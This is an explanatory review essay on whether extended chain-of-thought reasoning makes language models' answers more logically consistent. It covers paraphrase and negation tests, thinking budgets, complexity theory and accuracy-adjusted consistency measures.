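# Does extended reasoning make language models' answers more logically consistent?

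## What consistency means and what extra thinking is

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that its answers to two questions will be consistent. For example, *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) reports that Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?". Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how long it runs. Researchers disagree about whether the extra reasoning removes such contradictions or only produces better arguments for answers that still conflict.

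Consistency means agreement among answers that should agree, whether or not they are true. A contradiction is a pair of answers from one model that cannot both be true. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. If a model answered "no" to "Is an albatross an organism?" and "yes" to "Is it true that an albatross is not an organism?", its two answers would be consistent but both wrong. Accuracy and consistency are still related, because a model that made no mistakes could not contradict itself.

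### Kinds of consistency

The simplest kind of consistency is giving the same answer each time the same question is asked. Models usually pick each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same question can get different answers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, lies south of the Ajay River in India. It does, but the model answered No 126 times. An experimenter can remove this variation by always taking the most probable token (deterministic decoding). Any remaining disagreement between two versions of a question should then come from their wording.

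A paraphrase rewords a question and keeps its meaning, so it should keep the answer. "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and "Based on established facts, is the statement 'cats are mammals' accurate?" are such a pair, from Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. If Q⁰ is the original question, Q¹ to Qᵏ are its paraphrases and A(Q) is the model's answer, paraphrase invariance requires

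A(Q⁰) = A(Q¹) = … = A(Qᵏ).

Studies often report this kind of inconsistency as a "flip rate", but they don't all define it the same way. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about medical images, counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the yes-or-no answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the questions a model got right in the original wording and measures how often the most common result across all the wordings is wrong. Suppose a question has five paraphrases and exactly one of them turns a right answer wrong. The question has flipped under the *PSF-Med* rule but not under the other, and four of the ten possible pairs of paraphrases disagree. Flip rates under the *PSF-Med* rule also tend to rise as experimenters add paraphrases, so rates from sets of different sizes are hard to compare. For factual questions,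 *Same Question, Different Answers* grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted before looking for disagreement, so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

All of this depends on the wordings meaning the same thing. Faghih and colleagues had one model write the paraphrases, then discarded any that failed either a second check by that model or a test of whether each version implies the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions meant exactly the same thing in 92–98% of them, so a few apparent flips may be due to faulty paraphrases. Whether two wordings are equivalent can also depend on how they are read. "Some guests left" suggests that not all of them did, but read strictly, it leaves open whether they all left. According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), full-length reasoning moved two Qwen3 models, which the Chinese company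 Alibaba lets anyone download, towards the strict reading. Such a shift can change a model's answer without any error in logic.

Negation calls for opposite answers. Write z(p) for the truth value that a model assigns to a statement p. Calanzone and colleagues require

z(p) ⊕ z(¬p),

where ¬p is "not p" and ⊕ is "exclusive or": exactly one of the two is true. "True" to both breaks the rule, as with the albatross, and so does "false" to both. They also give a condition on probabilities that is enough to secure it, P(p is true) = 1 − P(¬p is true), but it works only if the model always gives its more probable answer. A model that puts 60% on p and 40% on not-p satisfies the equation. If it draws its answers at random, it will nonetheless answer "true" to both 24% of the time and "false" to both another 24%.

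Reversed comparisons work similarly. The correct answers to "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" cannot both be Yes. Two No answers also contradict each other unless X and Y are equal or the comparison is too vague to have an answer, so Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out ambiguous pairs, leaving 4,834. The salt-flat question is one half of such a pair. When the researchers asked the reverse, whether the Ajay River lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No in 198 of 200 runs. That answer is correct, but it contradicts the No that the model usually gave to the original question.

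The contrapositive of "if P then Q" is "if not Q then not P", and the two are logically equivalent. Gu and Chen give a model the rule "If it is raining, then the ground is wet", add that it is raining, and ask whether the ground is wet. The answer should stay Yes when the rule reads "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Calanzone and colleagues also illustrate the contrapositive with an albatross example that does not quite work. Llama 2 70B labelled "an albatross is not a living thing" false and "an albatross is not an organism" true. In the logic Calanzone and colleagues use, a conditional with a false first half counts as true, so these labels do not violate "if not a living thing, then not an organism". The second label does violate negation, because the model also labelled "an albatross is an organism" true.

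Some conflicts show up only across several related questions. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from 2022 in which the question-answering model Macaw answered Yes to "Is a magpie a bird?", Yes to "Does a bird have wings?" and No to "Does a magpie have wings?". These answers contradict each other only when all three are taken together.

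Gu and Chen measure several kinds of consistency at once. Each of their 350 question families contains a base question and four rewrites. Most rewrites, such as the contrapositive or a double negation, should not change the answer, while a negation flip ("Is the ground not wet?") should reverse it. Family consistency is the share of families in which the model gets all five versions right. The name is a little misleading, because this is at least as much a strict accuracy score as a consistency score. A model whose five answers were all wrong but consistent with one another would also fail.

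### Chains of thought, thinking modes and budgets

A chain of thought is the text a model writes to work towards an answer before giving it. The model computes each token from all the text before it, so each step it writes becomes input to the next. Most models will write a short chain if instructed to think step by step.

Reasoning training makes models routinely write long chains of thought. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model. The model attempts problems with checkable answers. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code the model wrote, and gives a reward if it is right. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make text like the rewarded text more probable. In the reasoning stage, the model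 is also rewarded for following the required format and keeping to one language. None of these rewards depends on comparing the model's answers to two related questions, so any improvement in consistency between answers would be a side effect.

Some developers then add a thinking mode that turns the long chain on or off. The Qwen Team at Alibaba, in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), first trained its largest models to reason at length, then fine-tuned them on a mix of examples with and without reasoning. To turn thinking off, the software starts the reply with an empty thinking section, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. Most of the smaller Qwen3 models instead learned both modes from the large ones, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains.

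A thinking budget limits how long the chain can be. When Qwen3 reaches the user's limit, the software stops the chain and inserts a sentence saying that time is short, and the model answers from what it has written so far. The Qwen Team did not train the model to do this; the ability appeared once it had learned its thinking and non-thinking modes. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tests models that take in images and video, also cuts chains short. Each model writes one chain of up to 2,048 tokens per question, without being told of any budget, and the experimenters then cut it at 0, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, so each shorter chain is the beginning of the longer ones. Other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, take an effort level instead of a token limit.

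These settings can mislead. Some models receive a slightly different prompt when the thinking budget is zero than when thinking is off, and in *S1Arena-MM* those models were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate at budget zero. A limit on the whole output is more misleading, because the reasoning can use up the tokens needed for the answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 256 tokens for reasoning and answer together on a set of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy was 18.0% with thinking on and 87.5% with thinking off. With thinking on, 98.6% of runs hit the limit, most of them before reaching an answer. Results with thinking on also depend on how much thinking is allowed. In *Sanzaru* (2026), where teams of agents must agree on how to handle a changing bomb, one model succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no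 cap.

Test-time compute is the computation a model does while answering. One way to use more of it is to generate a longer chain of reasoning, and another is to sample many answers and keep the most common one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calls the second method by its customary name, "self-consistency", but "majority voting" is plainer. A later step in a single chain can correct an earlier one, whereas separate samples are generated independently and cannot correct each other. Voting helps only when the wrong answers differ from one another.

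Voting can also make a model's answers more consistent over repeats but more contradictory over a reversed pair of questions. With one run of each question in the salt-flat pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash would answer No to both about 62% of the time (0.99 × 0.63). With a vote over many runs of each, it would give these two contradictory answers almost every time.

### Three experimental designs

Researchers have three ways to test how thinking affects consistency, and Gu and Chen use all three in one paper. They compare different models, such as the reasoning-trained o4-mini with GPT-5.4-mini. They prompt models to reason step by step. They also run GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini at two effort levels, none and high.

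Comparing different models can show which one contradicts itself less, but not why. Althoubi points out that reasoning models differ from other models in their training data, later training, size and how they split text into tokens, all at once. Any of these differences could explain a gap in consistency.

Prompting for step-by-step reasoning keeps the model fixed, which is an improvement, but the instructions change along with the amount of reasoning. Gu and Chen's plain prompt asks for exactly one of "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", while their other prompt tells the model to think about the logical structure of the problem, which is a hint. A model without reasoning training also tends to produce a short chain of reasoning, so a weak result from prompting is little evidence about the effect of long chains.

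In a same-weights comparison, the experimenter switches thinking on and off in one unchanged model. Althoubi does this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, holding the weights, question, sampling settings and grading fixed so that only the chain of thought differs. The Qwen Team's own evaluations used a different degree of randomness in each mode. An experimenter who copied those settings would change the randomness along with the thinking, which matters a good deal when the measure is agreement across repeated answers.

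Hosted models are harder to control. Althoubi reports that another researcher, Bahuguna, tried to turn thinking on or off in a hosted model, but the provider accepted the setting and ignored it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares instant and thinking modes in five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With closed models like these, outsiders have to rely on the provider's claim that both modes use the same weights.

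Even with open weights, a model with thinking turned off may still reason in its reply. On the school mathematics problems in *The Coupling Tax*, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 153 tokens with thinking off, compared with 744 with thinking on at the token budget where the two modes were equally accurate. A bare number would not take 153 tokens, so the reply probably included some working, which would make this a comparison between long and short chains of reasoning.

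Of the three designs, only the same-weights design isolates the effect of the chain, but it cannot measure the effect of reasoning training itself. Both modes run on weights that this training has already shaped. In the largest Qwen3 model, reasoning training raised the score on a mathematics competition from 70.1 to 85.1, and the Qwen Team added the non-thinking mode only afterwards, so turning thinking off does not restore the earlier model. If reasoning training made even quick answers more consistent, both modes would share the gain and the difference between them would not show it. Measuring that effect would require comparing the weights from before and after the training, with the chain off in both.

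There are three views about what such experiments should find. The first is that thinking removes contradictions, because a model that works through the steps can apply the logic that a quick answer skips. The second is that consistency rises only because accuracy does, since answers that are all correct cannot conflict. The third is that the chain is often a rationalization of an answer already fixed by something the chain does not mention, which is close to what *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls post-hoc reasoning.

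## The view that thinking removes contradictions

If a model contradicts itself because it answers too quickly, giving it room to work through the question should help. Gu and Chen come close to saying this. In their test, the reasoning-trained o4-mini handled contrapositives and double negations almost as well as a simple change to the passive voice, and they suggest that reasoning-optimized models "handle operator-level rewrites more robustly". Operators are words such as "not", "if" and "all", which determine how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts. Gu and Chen do not explain how a chain of thought would produce this robustness, but there are several possible mechanisms, some supported by proofs and others only plausible.

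### How a chain could help

The simplest mechanism is to resolve negations one at a time. One of Gu and Chen's questions puts three negations in front of "cats are mammals". It begins "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that" and adds another "it is NOT the case that" before the statement about cats. A chain can start from the innermost statement and work outwards:

- "Cats are mammals" is true.
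- "It is not the case that cats are mammals" is therefore false.
- "It is not true that it is not the case that cats are mammals" is therefore true.
- The whole statement, with the third negation in front, is therefore false.

The answer is "No". On each line, the model reverses one truth value it has just written down. A model that answers immediately has to get from the whole sentence to "No" without writing any intermediate steps, and the familiar link between cats and mammals favors "Yes". People also often use "Is it not the case that…?" to invite agreement. Someone who reads the outermost negation that way has only two left and will answer "Yes". The capital letters make the literal reading more likely, and a chain of thought can at least show which reading the model has adopted.

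A chain of thought can also restate differently worded questions in the same way. Asked "Based on established facts, is the statement 'cats are mammals' accurate?", a model might begin by writing that the question is whether cats are mammals. It might write the same sentence for "Is it true that cats are mammals?", and the two chains would then continue from nearly the same text. However, the original wording stays in the input and can influence every later token. The model also has to write the restatement before doing any other reasoning, so it may misread a difficult question and then reason correctly about the wrong one.

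Deriving an answer could also be more reliable than recalling one associated with a particular phrase. If Macaw had first written that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, it could have concluded in one step that a magpie has wings. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) cites a theoretical version of this argument from Zhu and colleagues (2024). Zhu and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer that has learned to go from A to B and from B to C does not thereby learn to go from A to C, and they took this as a reason for explicit step-by-step reasoning. (A transformer is the type of network behind essentially all large language models.) Derivation only helps if the model recalls the same facts when a question is reworded, because it will derive different answers from different facts.

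A model can also check a draft answer. If it has drafted "Yes" to the triple negation, it can count the negations, find three and change the answer to "No". Catching a conflict between its answers to two questions is harder. When a user asks them in separate conversations, the model cannot see its other answer, so it would have to think of the other question and answer it as part of the check.

Reinforcement learning might strengthen all of these habits. Suppose the training problems express the same logical form in many wordings. Answering "Yes" whenever "cats" and "mammals" appear together would earn a reward for only some wordings, whereas working out the logic would earn it for nearly all of them, so training should favor working out the logic. This depends on how varied the wordings are, and Gu and Chen leave open whether the training signal explains where reasoning helped in their test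 and where it failed.

### Stacked negations and the parity problem

Each negation reverses a truth value, so an even number of them leaves it unchanged and an odd number reverses it. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the value of a statement p with n negations in front of it is

z(¬ⁿp) = z(p) ⊕ (n mod 2),

where n mod 2 is the remainder after dividing n by 2. Deciding whether a count is odd or even is called the parity problem. It is trivial to solve one item at a time, but some kinds of parallel computation cannot solve it at all for long inputs.

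A transformer computes largely in parallel, passing its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) treats that number as constant regardless of the input's length. A long question therefore gets no more consecutive steps of computation than a short one. A chain of thought adds another pass for every token the model writes, and each pass builds on the ones before.

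Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analyze how much computational power intermediate tokens add. Earlier research, including their own, had shown that a transformer without these tokens can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple logic gates, including "majority" gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with input length. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a chain whose length grows logarithmically with input length raises this limit only slightly, and they could not find a concrete problem that such a short chain would help solve.

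A chain that grows in proportion to the input is much more useful. Under some technical assumptions about the network, it lets a transformer simulate any finite-state machine, which reads one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, one of a fixed set. Parity needs two states, "unchanged" and "reversed", and the four lines about cats in effect record such a machine at work. If the chain can grow as any polynomial in the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

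The TC⁰ limit does not rule out models handling stacked negations without a chain. The task is to compute parity, which is whether the number of negations is odd or even, and parity is inside TC⁰ because majority gates can be used to count. The finite-state machines that are out of reach without a chain are more complicated, and the order of the symbols matters in them. That result assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

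The conclusion about parity also depends on how precisely the network stores numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to store a count. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) keeps the number of bits constant. Without a chain, such a network can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Parity is not in AC⁰, by a classic theorem. With a chain of T steps, the same network can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that small choices like this in the mathematical model can change the results significantly.

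Whichever version is closer to real models, all these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. With at most three negations, there are so few cases that a fixed network could memorize what to do in each. It could also work in rounds, combining neighboring negations in pairs, so that each round doubles the number it can handle. Three negations would take two rounds, and current models have dozens of layers. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) proves something similar for a different reasoning task. A network of constant depth needs a chain of thought to solve that task, but a network whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length does not. So a shortage of layers cannot be why models fail on two or three negations, and the theory does not explain the failures in Gu and Chen's test.

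The theory is more relevant to questions that nest "and", "or" and "not" inside one another. Counting is not enough to answer these, because the result depends on how the operators are arranged. A standard version of this task is to work out the output of a logic circuit. In the experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, chains of thought greatly raised accuracy on this task, especially in networks with few layers.

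### Learning the steps

A network may be able to represent a solution and still fail to learn it. Kim and Suzuki study a harder form of parity in which only some bits of the input count and the network must learn which ones. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. Here that direction contains almost no information about which bits count, because the correct answers for one set of bits are uncorrelated with those for any other set. A network that has identified all but one of the relevant bits still does no better than chance.

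Intermediate steps make the problem much easier. Kim and Suzuki break it into a tree of two-bit parities and prove that a one-layer transformer can learn the whole tree in a single update if training supplies the correct result of every earlier step. If the network has to continue from its own results, it can still learn k relevant bits in log₂ k updates (five for 32 bits), but it needs a check that blanks out later steps when the earlier ones are uninformative.

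Their experiments, on 64-bit inputs, also show how a chain can fail. When the answer depended on 32 of the bits, a network that produced intermediate steps but was trained only on the final answer never did better than guessing. Another network was trained on every step but had to build on its own unchecked mistakes, and its final answers were no better. The networks that learned the task either received the correct earlier steps during training or had the check.

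This is only a loose analogy for negation. Every "NOT" in the question about cats is visible, so the model does not have to discover which words matter. But the first failure is a problem for the argument from reinforcement learning, because rewarding the right final answer may not be enough to teach the right steps. Language models do have an advantage over Kim and Suzuki's networks because they have already learned from human text to write plausible steps, and a reward can select among those.

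The second failure applies to any chain. Suppose a model reverses a truth value correctly with probability q at each step, and its errors are independent. Two errors cancel out, so after n steps the answer is right with probability

½ [1 + (2q − 1)ⁿ].

If a model works through three negations one at a time, its final answer is right 97% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, but only 76% of the time when each step is 90% reliable, assuming that errors are independent and that two errors cancel out. Writing out the steps helps only if the model is better at single steps than at the whole question.

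### What happens inside the network

Models have trouble with single negations too. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of two candidate next words. The right word was more probable for 92–97% of the prompts without a negation, but for only 45–58% of those with one. Adding the negation shifted the probabilities towards the right word in at least 95% of cases, but often not by enough to make it the more probable of the two.

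Zhou and colleagues trace part of the problem to attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. Some of the attention in the middle and later layers makes the model more likely to produce words that commonly occur with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When the researchers disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and by 8 to 21 percentage points across the six models. These figures use the best-performing choice of layer for each model, and about a third of the answers were still wrong.

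Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested whether models change their answers when a question is negated. They used about 105,000 pairs of questions drawn from six existing tests, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37–71% of cases, depending on the model. Newer commercial models also did this, with Claude Sonnet 5 repeating its answer in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. When models did change their answers, the new answer was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

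The researchers swapped internal activity between runs on the original and negated questions to find out how the models make the change. In Gemma 3 12B, which they studied most closely, information about the negation first reaches the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". By the middle layers it has reached the end of the question, where it takes a similar form whatever the question is about. The network then retrieves less information pointing to "Madrid", strengthens the general category of cities, and promotes a default city, such as "Paris". This default depends little on which answer the model has to avoid, so the models were especially likely to repeat the original answer when it was also the default.

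The same process runs more weakly when the model fails. One part of Gemma's attention normally retrieves the original answer from words such as "Spain". The share of attention it gave to those words fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, and from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original answer. In a separate set of 606 failures, the researchers strengthened the changes that negation causes, and repetition fell from 100% to 58%. Models also repeated themselves more often when they were more confident in the original answer. The researchers did not find stronger retrieval of that answer in the failures in any of the four models they examined, so this is only a correlation.

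These results offer a better explanation than depth for how thinking could remove contradictions. If the network's correction for "not" is often too weak, a chain of thought could add a second, explicit correction. Yoon and colleagues cite research suggesting that people understand a negated statement by first retrieving its meaning without the "not" and then using that to decide what to exclude. The models do not do this internally, but a chain of thought could do it by writing, "The capital of Spain is Madrid, so any other city will do." Yoon and colleagues did not test this, as they used only single negations and did not compare thinking on with thinking off. An explicit correction could also backfire. Zhou and colleagues mention a finding by Mann and colleagues (2025) that "not X" can make X more accessible to a model, so writing "not Madrid" might make "Madrid" a more likely answer.

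### What the view predicts

If thinking removes contradictions by working through the logic, it should help most with logical operators, especially stacked negations and contrapositives. It should make little difference when a sentence is merely put in the passive voice, because that leaves little to work out. In Gu and Chen's results with GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort raised family consistency on nested negation from 50% to 94%, which fits the first prediction. Merely prompting for step-by-step reasoning changed overall family consistency by at most 1.4 points, so if the view is right, the kind of reasoning chain matters a good deal.

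If models failed because they lacked depth, thinking would help only with long or complicated questions, but if they failed because the correction for "not" is too weak, thinking should also help with a single negation.

Gains should also grow with the amount of thinking until the chain covers all the necessary steps, then level off. A question with three negations takes only a few sentences to work through, so gains should stop early. They should continue for longer on questions with more operators. Once a model has reached the right answer, more thinking should not make the answer worse unless the extra steps introduce errors.

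## The view that consistency rises only because accuracy does

A model that makes few mistakes has few chances to contradict itself. So if thinking makes a model more accurate, contradictions should become rarer even if the model answers each question in isolation. On this view, a fall in contradictions is evidence of greater coherence only if it is larger than the gain in accuracy can explain.

Few researchers defend this view as a complete account of language models, but several rely on the reasoning behind it. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in paraphrase and in several languages. Its answers agreed more often on questions it had answered correctly than on those it got wrong. They infer that some of the agreement arose because the model had learned the right answer separately in each language. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos,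 Meding and Wichmann (2020) similarly argue that two highly accurate observers in image recognition will agree on many images by chance alone. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), also about vision, concludes that raw agreement "mostly restates accuracy".

Gu and Chen disagree, at least about language models, and list "Accuracy ≠ consistency" among their main findings. To decide between the two positions, we would need to know how many contradictions ordinary errors would produce.

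### The baseline

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability a, and its negation correctly with the same probability. Two right answers are opposites, as they should be, and so are two wrong ones. The model therefore contradicts itself exactly when it gets one right and the other wrong. If its errors are independent, the probability of that is

a(1 − a) + (1 − a)a = 2a(1 − a).

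The formula gives a contradiction rate of 32% when a is 0.80 and 9.5% when a is 0.95. Raising accuracy by 15 points would thus remove about 70% of the contradictions without any change in how the model relates the two questions. The formula is one minus the chance agreement that Geirhos and colleagues calculate for two observers, with the observers replaced by the two versions of a question.

Models often do worse on negated questions, so the error rates on the original and negated questions, e₁ and e₂, may differ. If x is the probability that both answers are wrong, the contradiction rate is e₁ + e₂ − 2x. When the errors coincide as often as possible, x equals the smaller error rate and the contradiction rate is |e₁ − e₂|. The contradiction rate is e₁ + e₂ if the errors never coincide, which is possible only when that sum is at most 1. For example, with errors on 5% of the original questions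 and 20% of the negations, the contradiction rate can be anywhere from 15% to 25%, and it would be 23% if the errors were independent.

A model's position in this range depends on why it makes mistakes. If it has a fact wrong but handles "not" correctly, it will get both versions wrong without contradicting itself. If it has the fact right but ignores the "not", it will contradict itself every time.

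For a set of five versions, the probability of getting all of them right is a⁵ if errors are independent.

| Accuracy on each version | Contradictions on pairs, independent errors | Most contradictions possible on pairs | All five versions right, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 3% |
| 80% | 32% | 40% | 33% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 10% | 77% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 2% | 95% |

At high accuracy, the baseline contradiction rate, which assumes independent errors, is close to the maximum possible, so a very accurate model can contradict itself less often than the baseline but not much more often.

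Errors are rarely independent in practice, because some questions are harder than others. Imagine a model that always answers half of its questions correctly, in either version, and gets each version of the other half right 60% of the time. Its accuracy is 80%, but it contradicts itself on 24% of pairs, not 32%. In general, if a varies from question to question around an average ā, the expected rate is

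2ā(1 − ā) − 2Var(a),

where Var(a) is the variance of a. Falling somewhat below the baseline is therefore normal, and does not show that the model has connected the two questions.

### Scores that mislead

A model that answers "no" to every question is perfectly consistent across paraphrases but contradicts itself on every negation pair. For example, it answers "no" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. Its accuracy on these pairs is exactly 50%. How it ranks against other models on consistency depends on whether researchers test paraphrases or negations. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) reports a less extreme case, in which a model reached 100% consistency but its accuracy was too low for the score to mean much.

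A score that requires every version to be correct, such as Gu and Chen's family consistency, has the opposite fault, because it treats consistently wrong answers as inconsistent. The score also falls quickly as ordinary errors accumulate over five questions.

Differences in accuracy are enough to explain Gu and Chen's most striking result. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 both answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, yet their family consistency was 60.3% and 86.6%. The base question is usually the easiest of the five versions, and the smaller model is clearly worse at contrapositives and double negations. Gu and Chen's results for each type of rewrite imply an accuracy over all five versions of roughly 90% for GPT-5.4-mini and roughly 97% for GPT-5.4. Independent errors at those rates would produce family consistency of about 60% and 85%, close to the observed figures.

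*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) makes the same kind of calculation for a task in which models judge how prone a clinical trial is to bias. Ten of the questions about each trial depend on earlier answers, and a model is completely consistent only if its answers respect all ten dependencies. Raising the success rate on single questions to the tenth power gave predicted rates of complete consistency of 89.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.9% for Qwen3 32B and 2.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. The actual rates were 89.0%, 8.8% and 0%. The shortfalls may have arisen because the ten dependencies were not equally difficult, which makes the product of their success rates lower than the average rate raised to the tenth power.

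Even consistency scores designed to be independent of accuracy can depend on it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run an agent several times on each task and score its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. If the average success rate over many tasks is 50%, the average score can be anything from 0 to 1. If it is 95%, the average score cannot fall below 0.81, so very high accuracy guarantees a high consistency score.

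### Measures that separate the two

One remedy is to divide the observed contradiction rate by the baseline, using the error rates for each version. A ratio of 1 means that the model contradicts itself as often as independent errors would imply, and 0 means that it never does. The always-"no" model has a ratio of 2 if half of the original questions have the answer "yes". This ratio is equivalent to a standard correction for chance agreement, Cohen's kappa, which Geirhos and colleagues use in the form

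κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The ratio is simply 1 − κ.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes two limits of kappa that also apply to the ratio. The ratio is undefined for a perfect model, which has no errors to compare, and it becomes unreliable well before accuracy reaches 100%. With 350 pairs and 99% accuracy, the baseline is only about seven contradictions, so three more or fewer change the ratio substantially. The ratio's range also narrows when accuracy differs between the two versions. With error rates of 5% and 20%, the ratio is 0.65 even when the model's errors coincide as often as possible.

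A second measure is how often the model repeats a wrong answer when given another version of the same question. Ohmer and colleagues regard agreement on a wrong answer as stronger evidence of a single underlying belief. A model can learn the right answer independently from English and German text, but it is less likely to learn the same error from both. The measure works best for open questions, such as the capital of Morocco, which have many possible wrong answers. If a question has only two possible answers, any two mistakes on paraphrases agree automatically. For such questions, if accuracy were 80% and errors were independent, the second answer would match the first 80% of the time when the first was right and 20% when it was wrong. Agreement should therefore be lower for wrong answers, and only a figure well above 20% would suggest that the two mistakes are connected. Even then, the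 cause could be a bias towards "no" or a misconception common in every language.

Researchers can also compare a model with others of the same accuracy. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, do this for pairs of questions, where consistency means getting both right. If there are n pairs and the model gives r right answers, they work out every way of distributing those r answers over the 2n questions. The share of these arrangements that leaves exactly c pairs completely right is

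P(c | r) = C(n, c) · C(n − c, r − 2c) · 2^(r − 2c) / C(2n, r),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The first factor chooses the pairs that are completely right, the second chooses the pairs that get a single right answer, and the power of 2 covers which half of each of those pairs is right. "Relative consistency" is the sum of P(c | r) for all values of c up to the observed one. A high figure means that an equally accurate model would rarely do better by chance.

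Relative consistency can fall even when accuracy and consistency both rise. Suppose two models each answer 100 pairs of questions. The first gets 130 of the 200 questions right and 45 pairs completely right, and the second gets 150 questions and 55 pairs. If the correct answers were placed at random, the models would average about 42 and 56 complete pairs. The second model is therefore slightly less consistent than its accuracy implies, and its relative consistency is 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the first. Johnson and Marasović found a real case on a reading test about negation. A change in training raised a model's accuracy from 66.8% to 68.1% and the share of pairs completely right from 43.4% to 44.4%, but relative consistency fell from 26.6% to 19.4%.

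The method assumes that all questions are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is untrue. Differences in difficulty make right answers cluster in the same pairs, and on a large test even mild clustering raises the score to its maximum. On one test with 844 pairs, three versions of a model all scored 100%, although their accuracy ranged from 65.7% to 76.6%.

The difficulty of the problems affects how consistent a model appears. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a model solves an easy problem given that it has solved a harder one built from it. If the two results were independent, this rate would equal the model's accuracy on the easy problems. Llama 2 70B solved only 34.5% of the easy programming problems but scored 74.7% on consistency, probably because the few hard problems it could solve had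 especially easy counterparts. GPT-4 Turbo's consistency was higher, at 88.1%, but barely above its 85.5% accuracy on the easy problems. Ranking the models by raw consistency would mostly rank them by ability, since the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy on the hard programming problems was 0.80.

### Equal accuracy, unequal consistency

If accuracy alone explained consistency, equally accurate models would contradict themselves equally often. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that their measure of systematic contradiction is not simply a proxy for accuracy, citing two Claude models that had broadly similar accuracy but markedly different scores on the measure.

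Faghih and colleagues' results with paraphrases provide evidence for and against the accuracy view. On school mathematics problems, five models with 94–95% accuracy on the original wording, three from OpenAI and two from the Qwen3 family, gave conflicting results on 15–17% of paraphrase sets. The similarity across developers fits the accuracy view. But the models' accuracy over all wordings averaged about 89%. If errors were independent, even two wordings of the same question would conflict about 20% of the time at that accuracy, so the errors must have clustered in particular questions. Faghih and colleagues also found that the gap between how often a model got at least one wording right and how often it got all of them right was widest for models of middling accuracy, as the baseline would suggest.

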